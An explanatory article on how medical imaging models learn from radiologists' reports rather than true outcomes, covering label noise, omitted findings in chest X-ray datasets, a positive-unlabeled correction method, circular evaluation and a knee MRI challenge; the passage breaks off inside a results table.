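# Learning from what experts wrote instead of what turned out true

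## Expert descriptions, human preferences and outcomes as training targets

To build most machine-learning systems, a developer collects examples such as scans, questions or game positions, attaches an answer (the training target) to each, and adjusts a program (the model) until its answers come close to the targets. In medicine, and in much work on language models, the target is something a person wrote, chose or approved, because nobody recorded the true answer or because finding it would have cost too much. The model is then trained on that person's mistakes too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both inputs and answers imperfectly, so models trained on them can repeat and even enlarge the health system's errors.

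### One scan, four targets

Suppose a CT scan shows a solid nodule, one centimetre across, in the lung of a 45-year-old woman who has never smoked. Whether the nodule is cancer is the true state, which nobody knows on the day of the scan. A developer training a model to recognise cancer on scans like hers could label the scan with any of four answers.

The radiologist's report is the easiest training target to obtain because the hospital already has it on file. But a radiologist writes it for another doctor, with a particular question in mind, and may leave out findings that seem irrelevant.

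Labels can also come from a panel of experts, which costs more. For LIDC-IDRI, the most popular public collection of lung nodules, several radiologists rated how likely each nodule was to be malignant on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* that the radiologists rated every nodule on the assumption that it belonged to a 60-year-old male smoker. The woman's nodule would therefore be rated without regard to her own age, sex or smoking history.

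A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope, comes much closer to the true state. But Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep learning workflow in radiology* that the sample may not represent the whole lesion and that pathologists differ among themselves.

The last candidate target is the woman's health a year later. The National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT screening, used biopsy or surgery to confirm cancers, but counted a patient as free of cancer after at least a year of follow-up. A patient with a slow-growing tumour could therefore be misclassified.

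The report and the panel's rating are expert descriptions. The biopsy and the patient's later health are outcomes, because they show what turned out to be the case without relying on the opinion being tested. The same document can be either, depending on whose opinion is being tested. A pathologist's diagnosis is an outcome for a model that reads CT scans but an expert description for a model that reads pathology slides. Some records that look like outcomes are actually decisions. A diagnosis in a patient's file may reflect one clinician's subjective judgement, according to *Bias in medical AI*. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If a hospital admits people unevenly, the model learns that unevenness.

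Databases often contain only a proxy, or stand-in, for what matters. In his slides for *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) contrasted the disease behind heart attacks, a blockage in the coronary arteries, with two variables a model might predict instead. These were troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and ST-elevation, a pattern on the electrocardiogram. Health systems have also used future medical spending as a proxy for medical need, a case that *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines.

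A dataset may call any of these "ground truth", but the name doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scans, surgery and tissue analysis as candidates for ground truth in endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Each can fail. Scans miss superficial lesions. Surgeons cannot see inside an ovary that contains a cyst, and when they burn a lesion away, the pathologist has no tissue to examine. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* covers 186 studies of cancer imaging. Half used tissue, follow-up or a definitive scan as their reference, and only 3% explained their choice. The 2024 update of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical imaging AI, replaced "ground truth" with the more modest "reference standard", according to *Artificial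 Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*.

Bergström, Yue and Johansson (2025), in *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?*, measured how much a description and a later outcome can differ as training targets. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A model that read only the text of radiology reports reached 0.985 when the target was a diagnosis that software had extracted from those same reports. When the target was readmission to hospital within 12 months, in a different group of patients, a text model reached 0.607 and the best image model reached 0.613. Readmission depends on many things that no scan shows, so a developer who replaces a description with a distant outcome may get a target that better reflects what happened to the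 patient but is much harder to learn.

### Three ways of training

In supervised training, the model takes in an example and produces an answer, usually a probability such as "cancer, 30%". A formula measures how far that answer is from the target, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the distance, repeating this over thousands or millions of examples. The procedure never checks the target against the patient's actual condition. A model trained on experts' answers will therefore mimic those specific experts, including their systematic errors and omissions (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology*).

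Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks with no single right answer, such as replying to a question in a chat. People compare two replies and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a score. In the common version, if one reply scores *d* points above another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is 2. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The training target is therefore predicted approval, which depends on truth only to the extent that the people comparing replies noticed it and cared about it.

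Reinforcement learning on results removes the human judge. The model attempts a task many times, and a check shows whether each attempt succeeded, such as by winning a game, producing a proof that a proof checker accepts, or writing a program that passes its tests. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to know the right move beforehand, so the model can find moves that no expert would have written down. The check still has to be sound, since a program can pass its tests and be wrong. It also has to be quick and repeatable, which is harder to achieve in medicine. The woman's nodule yields one result, perhaps after a year, and nobody can repeat that year with a different decision.

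### Random and systematic error

Experts make enough errors that the choice of training target matters. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists' day-to-day error rate is 3–5% and that disagreement between readers is nearly 25% on certain tasks. Whether a model learns these errors depends more on where they occur than on how many there are.

Suppose a careless labeller marks 10,000 chest X-rays and gets a random 20% wrong. If 500 of the scans show fluid around the lungs, about 400 of those will be labelled "fluid" and about 100 "no fluid". Nothing in the images distinguishes the 100, so a model that fits the labels best will give "fluid" a probability of 80%, and its top answer will be correct. With ten times as many scans, the split would be about 4,000 to 1,000, and the model would favour the correct answer more reliably.

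Suppose a more careful labeller gets everything right except that they never mark small nodules behind the heart. If 200 of the 10,000 scans show such a nodule and nothing else, this labeller is right 98% of the time, far better than the careless one. But all 200 scans are labelled "clear", so the model learns to call such scans clear. A million scans would include 20,000 like these, all with the same wrong label, so the model would still learn to miss the nodules, whereas a model trained on the careless labeller's work could learn to find them given enough data.

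Experiments support the first half of this. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in 101 were then correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. The network still got more than 90% of a clean test set right. In a variant with 20 bad labels for each good one, they skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the right one. Noisier labels did require more data. To reach 90%, the network needed 2,000 correctly labelled images when noisy labels outnumbered them 10 to 1, and 10,000 when the ratio was 50 to 1.

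In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training of deep learning-based echocardiography*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) added errors to the labels in a set of 500 heart ultrasound images. The labels were outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle. Random errors barely affected the trained network. Systematic errors, such as always shrinking the outline or always labelling the heart muscle as part of the chamber it surrounds, hurt it more, although it performed well until they affected more than about half the images. The network probably tolerated these errors because Islam and colleagues chose which images to alter at random, so below the halfway mark correct outlines were still more common than wrong ones for any given kind of heart, whereas the careful labeller leaves no correct examples of the missed nodule.

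### Scoring a model against the people it copied

Suppose the careful labeller also marks the test set, where 2% of scans again have nodules behind the heart. A model that has copied the labeller's blind spot scores 100%, while a model that finds every nodule scores 98%, because the test counts the nodules it finds behind the heart as false positives, or false alarms. A test that measures only agreement with the experts cannot show that a model is better than they are, which is the circular test problem. Random errors in the test labels also distort scores. A model that was right about every scan would score about 80% against the careless labeller's answers.

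Lung nodule classification is a real example. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* presents NoduleX, a network trained and tested on LIDC nodules that the same four radiologists had classified, with an AUC of about 0.99. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction*, trained a different network on the LIDC ratings and then tested it on 180 nodules from another collection, each with a biopsy diagnosis. It correctly identified 88 of the 90 cancers but also classified 69 of the 90 benign nodules as malignant. The radiologists' ratings may not be the only cause of these false alarms, because doctors tend to biopsy nodules that look dangerous, so the benign ones in such a collection are likely to be hard cases. Still, testing against more LIDC ratings would not have revealed false alarms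 on nodules that the radiologists also considered suspicious.

Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, tested one model against both radiologists' routine readings and an expert panel's later diagnoses. They trained it on about 700,000 chest X-rays from public collections, with pneumonia labels taken from routine readings. On held-out X-rays labelled the same way, its AUC was 0.985. They also tested it on 430 hospital patients with suspected pneumonia, whom the panel had diagnosed afterwards from all the scans, laboratory results and clinical records, knowing how each patient had fared. There the AUC fell to about 0.74. Some of the fall must come from the patients, because pneumonia is harder to tell from conditions that resemble it than from a healthy chest. But senior radiologists who read the same X-rays scored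 between 0.72 and 0.78. The model was roughly as accurate as radiologists, whose readings it had been trained on, and the 0.985 mostly measured how closely it reproduced those routine readings.

Evaluation can be even more circular. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of commercial software for animal X-rays, objects that the study included the software's own readings in the consensus used to judge whether the software was right.

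When several people label the same cases, their labels can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator, even if the true answers are unknown. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) starts from the fact that two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9). Conversely, if a large group of annotators agree with one another 81% of the time, and their correct answers do not tend to fall on different cases, the average annotator is right at most 90% of the time. A model that matches the majority vote on, say, 93% of cases is then more accurate than the average annotator, provided that wherever the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A model that has learned a blind spot shared by all the annotators fails this condition.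 The method can therefore certify a model that has averaged out scattered mistakes, but it doesn't protect against shared ones such as the missed nodule behind the heart.

A group that shares a blind spot needs information from outside the group to correct it. That information is usually an outcome, and outcomes are slow to collect. In *SIIM*, a news report from a radiology informatics meeting (Allegretto, 2023), Obermeyer said that machine learning "should do better than humans, not just copy them", and that the data for one electrocardiogram study took several years to obtain. For any system of this kind, it is therefore worth asking what the training target recorded, what it omitted and whether an outcome was available. It is also worth asking how much money and time the outcome took to collect, and whether using it reduced the sample size or introduced new errors.

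For the LIDC nodules, the training target was a panel's impression of each nodule as if it belonged to an imaginary smoker, with no information about the actual patient. Outcomes were available for only 180 nodules, in a separate collection. A network that Zhang, Gu and colleagues trained on those biopsied nodules alone was right 62% of the time, scarcely better than the 61% of the network trained on radiologists' ratings, though it raised far fewer false alarms. They reached 67% by giving each LIDC nodule a new label, taken from the biopsied nodules it most resembled. They call this an expedient and see a large database of nodules with biopsy results as the long-term solution.

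## Chest X-ray models trained on reports that leave findings out

The big public collections of chest X-rays hold hundreds of thousands of images, far more than anyone would pay radiologists to label by hand. Hospitals already had written reports for these images, so the collections' builders used software to turn the reports into labels. When a radiologist left a finding out of a report, the labels leave it out too, and a model trained on them learns to repeat such omissions.

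### Turning a report into a label

Two of the most used collections are CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 from a Boston hospital. A program called the CheXpert labeller produced labels for both from the radiologists' reports. It searches each report for 14 categories, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Each category gets one of four labels (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021, *VisualCheXbert*). "Positive" means the radiologist reported the finding, "negative" that they ruled it out, "uncertain" that they hedged, and "blank" that they didn't mention it.

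Most classifiers need a yes or a no, so developers have to convert "uncertain" and blank labels. They change every "uncertain" to yes or every one to no, and they usually change blanks to no. "No pleural effusion" and no mention of the pleura then become the same training label, although only the first records that a radiologist looked for fluid and saw none.

The labelling software also misreads reports. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a MIMIC-CXR report on a lymphoma patient with a fever. The radiologist concluded that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. Better software could fix that error because the correct answer is in the report. An omission is harder to fix because a program can only guess at the missing finding from the rest of the report.

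### Why radiologists leave findings out

Jain and colleagues compared labels from images with labels from reports on 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists looked at the images alone and voted on each category. Another radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the images. The five found cardiomegaly in 151 studies, and in 101 of those the report label was negative (counting blanks as negative). In only 15 studies was the report label positive when the five had not found cardiomegaly.

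A radiologist then reviewed and explained the disagreements. Many were due to the setting. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, often so that staff can check the position of a tube, and radiologists may not report an enlarged heart again if it was already enlarged the day before. In one such case, the radiologist who wrote the report described a shadow at the base of the left lung but didn't mention the heart, which looked enlarged to the panel. Some findings seemed too minor to mention next to the patient's other problems. Others appeared in the body of the report but not in the summary, called the "impression", which was the only part that Jain and colleagues used. Some omissions were mistakes, including a missed effusion.

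Apart from the mistakes, these omissions only become errors when somebody reuses the report as a complete list of what the image shows.

Some disagreements were not omissions. The largest count, 223 cases of an enlarged "cardiomediastinum" (the heart and the structures around it), probably arose because the person labelling reports was told to mark only the most specific condition and leave its parent category blank. For effusion, the report label was positive in 65 studies where the panel saw none, and the reverse happened in 11. The reporting radiologists had often seen the patient's earlier X-rays and wrote of a "trace residual" effusion that nobody could confirm from one image. Here the report may well be the better record. The panel's vote is also an expert description, and nobody checked the votes or the reports against an outcome.

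### The two-radiologist study

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, counted omissions more directly. They drew 332 CheXpert X-rays, balanced by age, sex and whether the report mentioned an effusion, and asked radiologists to rate each finding from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". Four radiologists enrolled, but the analysis included only the two who contributed more than five annotations. The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist rated it probably or definitely present, then looked for it in both the body and the impression of the original report.

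| Finding | Seen by at least one reader | Of these, unmentioned (omission rate) | Reports with no mention | Of these, finding present (hidden positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 142 | 16 (11.3%) | 81 | 16 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 55 | 21 (38.2%) | 213 | 21 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 32 | 14 (43.8%) | 195 | 14 (7.2%) |

Both rates count the same omissions, but one divides them by all the cases of a finding and the other by all the reports that don't mention it. Radiologists left 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts out of their reports, or 44%. But most hearts are normal, so only 14 of the 195 reports that didn't mention cardiomegaly were for patients who had it. A developer who labels all 195 as negative will be right about 93% of the time but will still mislabel nearly half of the enlarged hearts. Radiologists rarely omitted effusions, but one in five reports that didn't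 mention an effusion was for a patient who had one, partly because effusions were so common in the sample.

These figures are rough. Counting a finding when either reader saw it produces more omissions than requiring both to agree, and with only 32 enlarged hearts, the true omission rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 61%. The rate was higher on the 500 studies that the panel of five had read, where Kobayashi and colleagues found no mention of cardiomegaly in the report-derived labels for 102 of 151 cases, or 68%. One likely reason is that those labels came from the impression alone.

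### What a model learns from mentions

Suppose radiologists mention a finding with the same probability *c* whenever it is present, and never mention it when it is absent. For any scan *x*,

P(mentioned | *x*) = *c* × P(present | *x*).

A model that fits the mentions perfectly will therefore output *c* times the true probability. Kobayashi and colleagues' count for cardiomegaly gives *c* = 18/32, or about 0.56, so a scan with an 80% chance of showing an enlarged heart scores about 0.45. If the hospital flags scans that score above 0.5, it will treat this scan as normal and flag only those with a true probability above about 89%. More data wouldn't help, as with the missed nodules behind the heart.

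As long as *c* is constant, the damage is limited. Multiplying every score by 0.56 leaves the scans in the same order, so the model's AUC doesn't change. A developer who knows *c* can divide the scores by it or lower the threshold.

The model's ranking of scans becomes unreliable when radiologists omit subtle cases more often than obvious ones. Suppose a faint streak at the bottom of a lung has a 60% chance of being atelectasis, and radiologists mention such streaks in 30% of the cases where they are. The model scores that scan 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3). Another scan shows a large, dense shadow that has only a 30% chance of being atelectasis, but radiologists mention such shadows in 90% of the cases where they are. That scan scores 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9) and ranks above the first, although it is half as likely to show atelectasis. Changing the threshold doesn't correct the order. The care setting could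 have a similar effect. Tubes and monitor leads are visible on an X-ray, so a model could learn that reports seldom mention enlarged hearts in patients with tubes and leads.

Kobayashi and colleagues saw what looks like the first kind of damage when they trained three existing report-writing models in the ordinary way, to reproduce radiologists' reports. They measured sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model reports, on effusion, atelectasis and cardiomegaly, and it fell in all six combinations of model and dataset. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, trained on CheXpert, it fell from 0.82 to 0.66. Specificity, the share of finding-free cases that a model correctly leaves alone, stayed at 0.87, so the model missed more cases without raising fewer false alarms. A standard measure of word overlap with the radiologists' reports more than doubled. Omissions in the reports may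 not be the only cause of the lower sensitivity, since further training can damage a model in other ways.

### Correcting for what nobody wrote down

If a blank doesn't mean "absent", a developer can treat it as unknown. The training data then consist of some confirmed positives (the mentions) and a large set of unlabelled scans, some healthy and others with the finding but no mention of it in the report. Statisticians call this positive-unlabeled learning. Some algebra makes it possible to learn what a healthy scan looks like even when no scan has a trustworthy "absent" label.

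Kobayashi and colleagues apply it to a form of the preference training used for chatbots. A language model edits a draft report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that leaves it out. The report-writing model assigns a probability *q* that the version with the finding is better for a given X-ray. If the finding is present, the penalty should be −log *q*, which is small when *q* is near 1. If it is absent, the penalty should be −log(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the finding is present and about 2.3 if it is absent.

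Let α be the prevalence, meaning the share of all scans that truly show the finding. Write *P*⁺ for the average "present" penalty over scans that show it, *P*⁻ for the average "absent" penalty over those same scans, and *N*⁻ for the average "absent" penalty over scans that don't. The loss that training ought to minimise is

*R* = α*P*⁺ + (1 − α)*N*⁻.

The trouble is *N*⁻, since nobody knows which scans lack the finding. But anyone can compute *A*⁻, the average "absent" penalty over all scans, mentioned or not. That pool is a mixture in known proportions:

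*A*⁻ = α*P*⁻ + (1 − α)*N*⁻.

Rearranging gives (1 − α)*N*⁻ = *A*⁻ − α*P*⁻, and substituting this into the first equation gives

*R* = α*P*⁺ + *A*⁻ − α*P*⁻.

A developer can now estimate every term on the right. The first rewards the model for including the finding where it is present. The second pushes the model towards leaving the finding out on every scan, which is wrong for the positives in the pool. The third cancels that push for those positives.

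If 200 of 1,000 scans show an enlarged heart and radiologists mention only 112 of them, ordinary training treats the other 888 scans as negatives, and 88 of those labels are wrong. The corrected version first counts all 1,000 scans as negatives. It then subtracts the penalty for 200 negatives and adds the penalty for 200 positives, estimating both from the average over the 112 mentioned cases, so each mentioned case stands in for about 1.8 real ones. On average, the total penalty is the same as it would be with correct labels.

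This works only if reports omit enlarged hearts at random and the developer knows α. Random omission means that the 112 enlarged hearts the reports mention look like the 88 they don't, and can stand in for them. If the developer sets α to 0.112, the share of scans with a mention, the correction leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. If the developer sets it to 0.3, training cancels 100 more negatives than it should, and the model starts to flag enlarged hearts in healthy people.

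The algebra also depends on every mention being true, which the effusion disagreements already put in doubt. A radiologist audited 70 of the edited pairs. Of these, 20 came from reports that documented the finding, and the preferred version was clearly correct in only 14 of those 20. In the audit notes, the radiologist attributed the problem to the original reports, whose authors had been more certain than one image could justify, perhaps because they had also seen a side view.

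Kobayashi and colleagues call their method PU-DPO. To make random omission a more believable assumption, they define findings narrowly, for example "small left-sided effusion", and apply it only within each type. The assumption then allows reports to omit subtle cases more often than obvious ones, provided the two fall into different types.

### What the correction achieved

PU-DPO worked when the experiment was set up to meet both of its assumptions. Kobayashi and colleagues took X-rays whose reports clearly stated that a finding was present or absent, half of each, and deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive mentions at random. They gave PU-DPO the true prevalence. For cardiomegaly with 30% of mentions deleted, ordinary preference training reached a sensitivity of 0.68, down from 0.77 with complete labels, and PU-DPO reached 0.78. Its specificity was somewhat lower, 0.87 against 0.91. For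 effusion with the same share deleted, the gain in sensitivity was smaller, from 0.73 to 0.76. A rival method, designed for preference data with errors in either direction, reached only 0.63 on effusion, probably because it was given no information about how many positives were missing.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction with the wrong prevalence. With 20% of the effusion mentions deleted and a true prevalence of 0.5, setting α, the assumed prevalence, to 0.4 produced a sensitivity of 0.69, the same as no correction. This follows from the algebra, since 40% of the reports still mentioned an effusion after the deletions. Setting α too high, at 0.6, raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity by two points. They conclude from this experiment that it is better to guess slightly high, but from their tests on real reports that guessing low is the safe choice. These conclusions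 can both be right, because in practice a higher α means fewer missed findings but more false alarms, and the better setting depends on which does more harm.

PU-DPO worked less well on real omissions. On the 500 studies with a panel vote, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how often each model reported a finding that the panel had confirmed and the original radiologist had left out. PU-DPO recovered noticeably more unmentioned atelectasis than uncorrected preference training did, but no more unmentioned cardiomegaly. They had also compared features extracted from the images of mentioned and unmentioned cases, and the two groups differed for cardiomegaly (p = 0.016). Cardiomegaly was the finding that radiologists omitted most, and the correction seems to have failed on it because they don't omit it at random.

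The test detected no difference for atelectasis or effusion, but with only 20 hidden effusions it could easily have missed a difference there. Kobayashi and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish consistent improvement. They also found gains on test sets of more than 40,000 cases each. On one of these, CheXpert, MedGemma's F1 score for atelectasis, which combines sensitivity with the share of the model's positive calls that are right, rose from 0.69 to 0.74. But those sets include only findings that a radiologist explicitly confirmed or ruled out, so they can't show whether a model finds what radiologists left unmentioned.

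### Why prevalence needs independent readers

The reports alone aren't enough to estimate α, because the share of scans with a mention gives only the product of the prevalence and the share of cases mentioned. In the example above, radiologists mentioned an enlarged heart in 11.2% of scans. That fits a prevalence of 20% with 56% of cases mentioned, but it fits a prevalence of 14% with 80% mentioned equally well.

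Kobayashi and colleagues estimate α from the images with a statistical method called best-bin estimation. They train a classifier to tell scans with a mention from scans without one, then compare what share of each group scores above a strict cut-off. Suppose 10% of the mentioned cases and 1% of the unmentioned scans score above it. If no healthy scan scores that high, about a tenth of the unmentioned scans must be hidden positives. But this holds only if the hidden positives score like the mentioned ones, which is the random-omission assumption again. If radiologists mostly leave out faint cases, few of those will clear the cut-off and the estimate will be too low.

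The remaining option is to have someone who hasn't relied on the report look at a sample of the scans whose reports don't mention the finding. Researchers have also made this comparison for knee MRI. The sample has to be larger than one might expect. Two radiologists who checked 195 reports that didn't mention cardiomegaly found 14 hidden cases, which narrows the hidden positive rate only to between 4% and 12%. In the set with a panel vote, the rate was at least 22%. The two samples differ in their patients, their readers and probably the part of the report that supplied the labels, so a developer would have to decide which one resembles the training data.

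Jain and colleagues trained a text model to predict, from the report, an image model's output for the X-ray, so that it could infer unmentioned findings from mentioned ones. This method also needed independent readings, because its final step adjusted the text model's output using the panel's labels. Agreement with the panel on cardiomegaly rose from an F1 of 0.46 to 0.62, while effusion stayed at 0.65. The average over eight categories rose from 0.54 to 0.68, but nearly half of that gain came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the original disagreement was mostly due to the labelling instructions.

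### When a report helps to train an image model

Besides taking labels from reports, developers also use whole reports for pre-training, in which an image model learns general features before it learns any particular task. In one popular approach, called alignment, the image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, a text model does the same for the report, and training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same patient. The alternative is self-supervision, which uses images alone, for example by hiding patches of an X-ray and having the model fill them in.

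Alignment rewards an image model only for keeping what radiologists write about, so it should help with tasks that reports cover well and hurt with the rest. Bergström and colleagues tested this with seven pre-trained models and five tasks. The tasks were to predict a diagnosis extracted from the report, the patient's age, discharge within three days, a diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries) within a year, and readmission within a year.

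Two models aligned with chest X-ray reports, GLoRIA and BioViL-T, did well on the extracted diagnoses when there were few labelled examples, but a self-supervised model, RAD-DINO, overtook them past about 1,000 examples. The two aligned models also fell behind on predicting age, which radiologists seldom discuss. A model given only the text predicted age with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the best image model. Age is visible in the X-ray, but alignment did little to train the models to retain it.

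The seven models also differ in size, design and training data, so it is hard to attribute any single gap to alignment. But size alone can't explain the result, because C2L, a small self-supervised model that did poorly on the diagnoses, beat the larger BioViL-T on age.

Aligned models did well at predicting discharge within three days when examples were scarce. Bergström and colleagues suggest that a condition named in the report, such as a collapsed lung, often determines whether a patient goes home soon. But BioViL-T was the worst model at predicting pulmonary hypertension a year ahead at every sample size, and the aligned models did no better on readmission. MRM, which learned to fill in missing image patches and missing words of the report, did well with few examples on all five tasks. The harm seems to come much more from making the report the only guide to what matters in an image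 than from using the report at all.

Reports can also help when the model learns its final task. Bergström and colleagues trained a "teacher" that saw both the X-ray and the report, then trained a "student" that saw only the X-ray to match a blend of the teacher's predictions and the true outcomes. For readmission with few examples, this method mattered more than the choice of pre-trained model, although two of the models gained nothing from it. On the extracted diagnoses, the student did no better than one whose teacher had seen only images. The teacher that saw reports could get the answer almost directly from them, and what it learned was of little use to a student that saw only the X-ray.

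### Scoring models against incomplete reports

Omissions distort test scores as well as training. The simplest problem is that a model given the report can find the answer in it, as the text model of Bergström and colleagues did. In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) used software to extract five findings from 15,000 reports, coding every unmentioned finding as absent. A classifier that read only those same reports reached an AUC of 0.979. It still reached 0.973 after they deleted the names of the five findings and a list of synonyms, since a radiologist's remarks on location, severity and treatment give the finding away. A classifier that saw two X-rays and no text reached 0.694, which understates what images can do because its image network was trained on everyday photographs and never adapted to X-rays. Adding the images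 to the full report lowered the score from 0.979 to 0.953.

A model given only the doctor's short note on why the scan was ordered, written before anyone had seen the images, scored 0.749, better than a model given the two X-rays. Some of this is real medical information, since patients sent for heart failure do have more fluid in their lungs. Some of it could also come from radiologists mentioning what the doctor asked about, and labels taken from reports can't be used to separate the two effects.

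The circular test problem also affects models that write reports, because developers usually score each draft against the radiologist's own report. An effusion that both leave out doesn't count as an error.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) built *RadRef* to score a draft against the X-ray instead. An image model estimates the probability *b* that each of 69 findings is present, and a language model labels each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the draft. Asserting a finding scores *b* − 0.75, denying it scores 0.25 − *b*, and leaving it out scores zero. If *b* = 0.9, asserting the finding scores 0.15, leaving it out scores zero, and denying it scores −0.65. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the scan and divides the total by the best score available for that X-ray, so a draft that leaves out a clear finding scores lower than one that asserts it.

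Schwartz and colleagues checked the scores against six radiologists' error counts for 200 reports. When two reports on the same X-ray differed in their number of omissions, RadRef ranked them correctly 70% of the time, excluding ties (guessing would give 50%). RadFact, which compares a draft with the radiologist's report, was right 56% of the time, and the best comparison-based methods were right 69% of the time. RadRef therefore roughly matched the best existing methods on omissions without needing a radiologist's report. In a second study, on 100 X-rays, its omission rankings had a correlation of 0.30 with two radiologists' judgements, while the radiologists' rankings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other.

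RadRef's weak point is its image model, a version of MedGemma. If that model learned from reports with missing findings, it may give low probabilities to the findings that radiologists tend to leave out, and RadRef would then miss the omissions it was meant to reveal. Schwartz and colleagues call for independent image-level labels to test this kind of method further.

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) found that how findings left off a checklist are interpreted can change how much a model seems to have improved. They trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A separate language model then read the checklist and a sentence from a report, such as "no pleural effusion", and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence. The checklist model earned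 a reward when this verdict matched the label derived from the report. It could leave findings off its checklist, and after training, three copies of the model listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings.

Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight checkers sentences that said a finding was absent when the checklist didn't mention it. In every case, the report-derived label also marked the finding as absent. One checker treated the omission as absence and accepted the sentence 1% of the time, while another did so 97% of the time. The checker used in training accepted 64% of the sentences, and MedGemma, which wasn't used in training, accepted 79%.

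This matters because the training procedure filled every gap with "absent" before passing the checklist to the checker. Vosoughi and colleagues measured the improvement from training on pairs of X-rays, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives zero for a checker that ignores the image. With the gaps left open, the gain was 3.8 points with the training checker and 7.0 with MedGemma. With the gaps filled, it was 6.0 with the training checker and 3.1 with MedGemma. Filling the gaps reversed which checker showed the larger gain, even though the checklists came from the same models and X-rays. Neither checker's measured gain changed by a statistically clear amount, but the difference between the two changes was statistically clear, at 6.2 points. On patients held back from development, that difference was 7.7 points.

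Filling the gaps didn't simply make the checkers more accurate. Most of them then accepted at least 97% of the denials that matched the label, but they also accepted at least 90% of those that contradicted it. When Vosoughi and colleagues penalised the models for leaving gaps, all three retrained models listed all 12 findings on every checklist, but none of the checkers detected any further gain in telling the X-rays apart.

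## Report labels compared with expert readings in knee MRI and CT

Measuring how far report-derived labels differ from expert readings requires both for the same images, and few collections include both. In 2026 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a competition that supplied both for knee MRI. The collection held more than 5,000 exams from 19 sites, with reports in a dozen languages. The competition was the society's first to use report text as well as images for training, according to RSNA (2026).

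### The knee challenge

Entrants trained their models on 4,407 exams, each with the report a radiologist had written during routine care. For 58 of these exams, two specialist radiologists and an adjudicator had also labelled 12 findings. These were tears of two ligaments (the ACL and the MCL) and of both menisci, osteoarthritis in three parts of the knee, effusion, synovitis (an inflamed joint lining), Baker's cyst (a swelling behind the knee), bone contusion and fracture. According to RSNA, expert radiologists also labelled the hidden test exams. The test exams came without reports, so models had to work from the images alone. Each model's score was its average AUC over the 12 findings.

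*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, by one entrant, Kooklan (2026), used the 58 exams to compare two sets of labels from a public repository. The first set came from a language model (Claude Opus 4.5) that read every report and gave each finding a probability. The second came from an image model that was trained on those report labels and then predicted the findings on exams outside its training set.

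Compared with the experts' labels, the report labels had an average AUC of 0.892 and the image model 0.896, which on so few exams is a tie. A plain average of the two reached 0.927. Its lead over the report labels was 0.035, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.052. Averaging helped because the two sources were wrong about different findings:

| Finding | Seen by experts | Report: present / absent / nothing | Report said present, experts saw none | AUC, report labels | AUC, image model |
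|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL tear | 24 | 23 / 1 / 0 | 0 of 34 | 0.996 | 0.912 |
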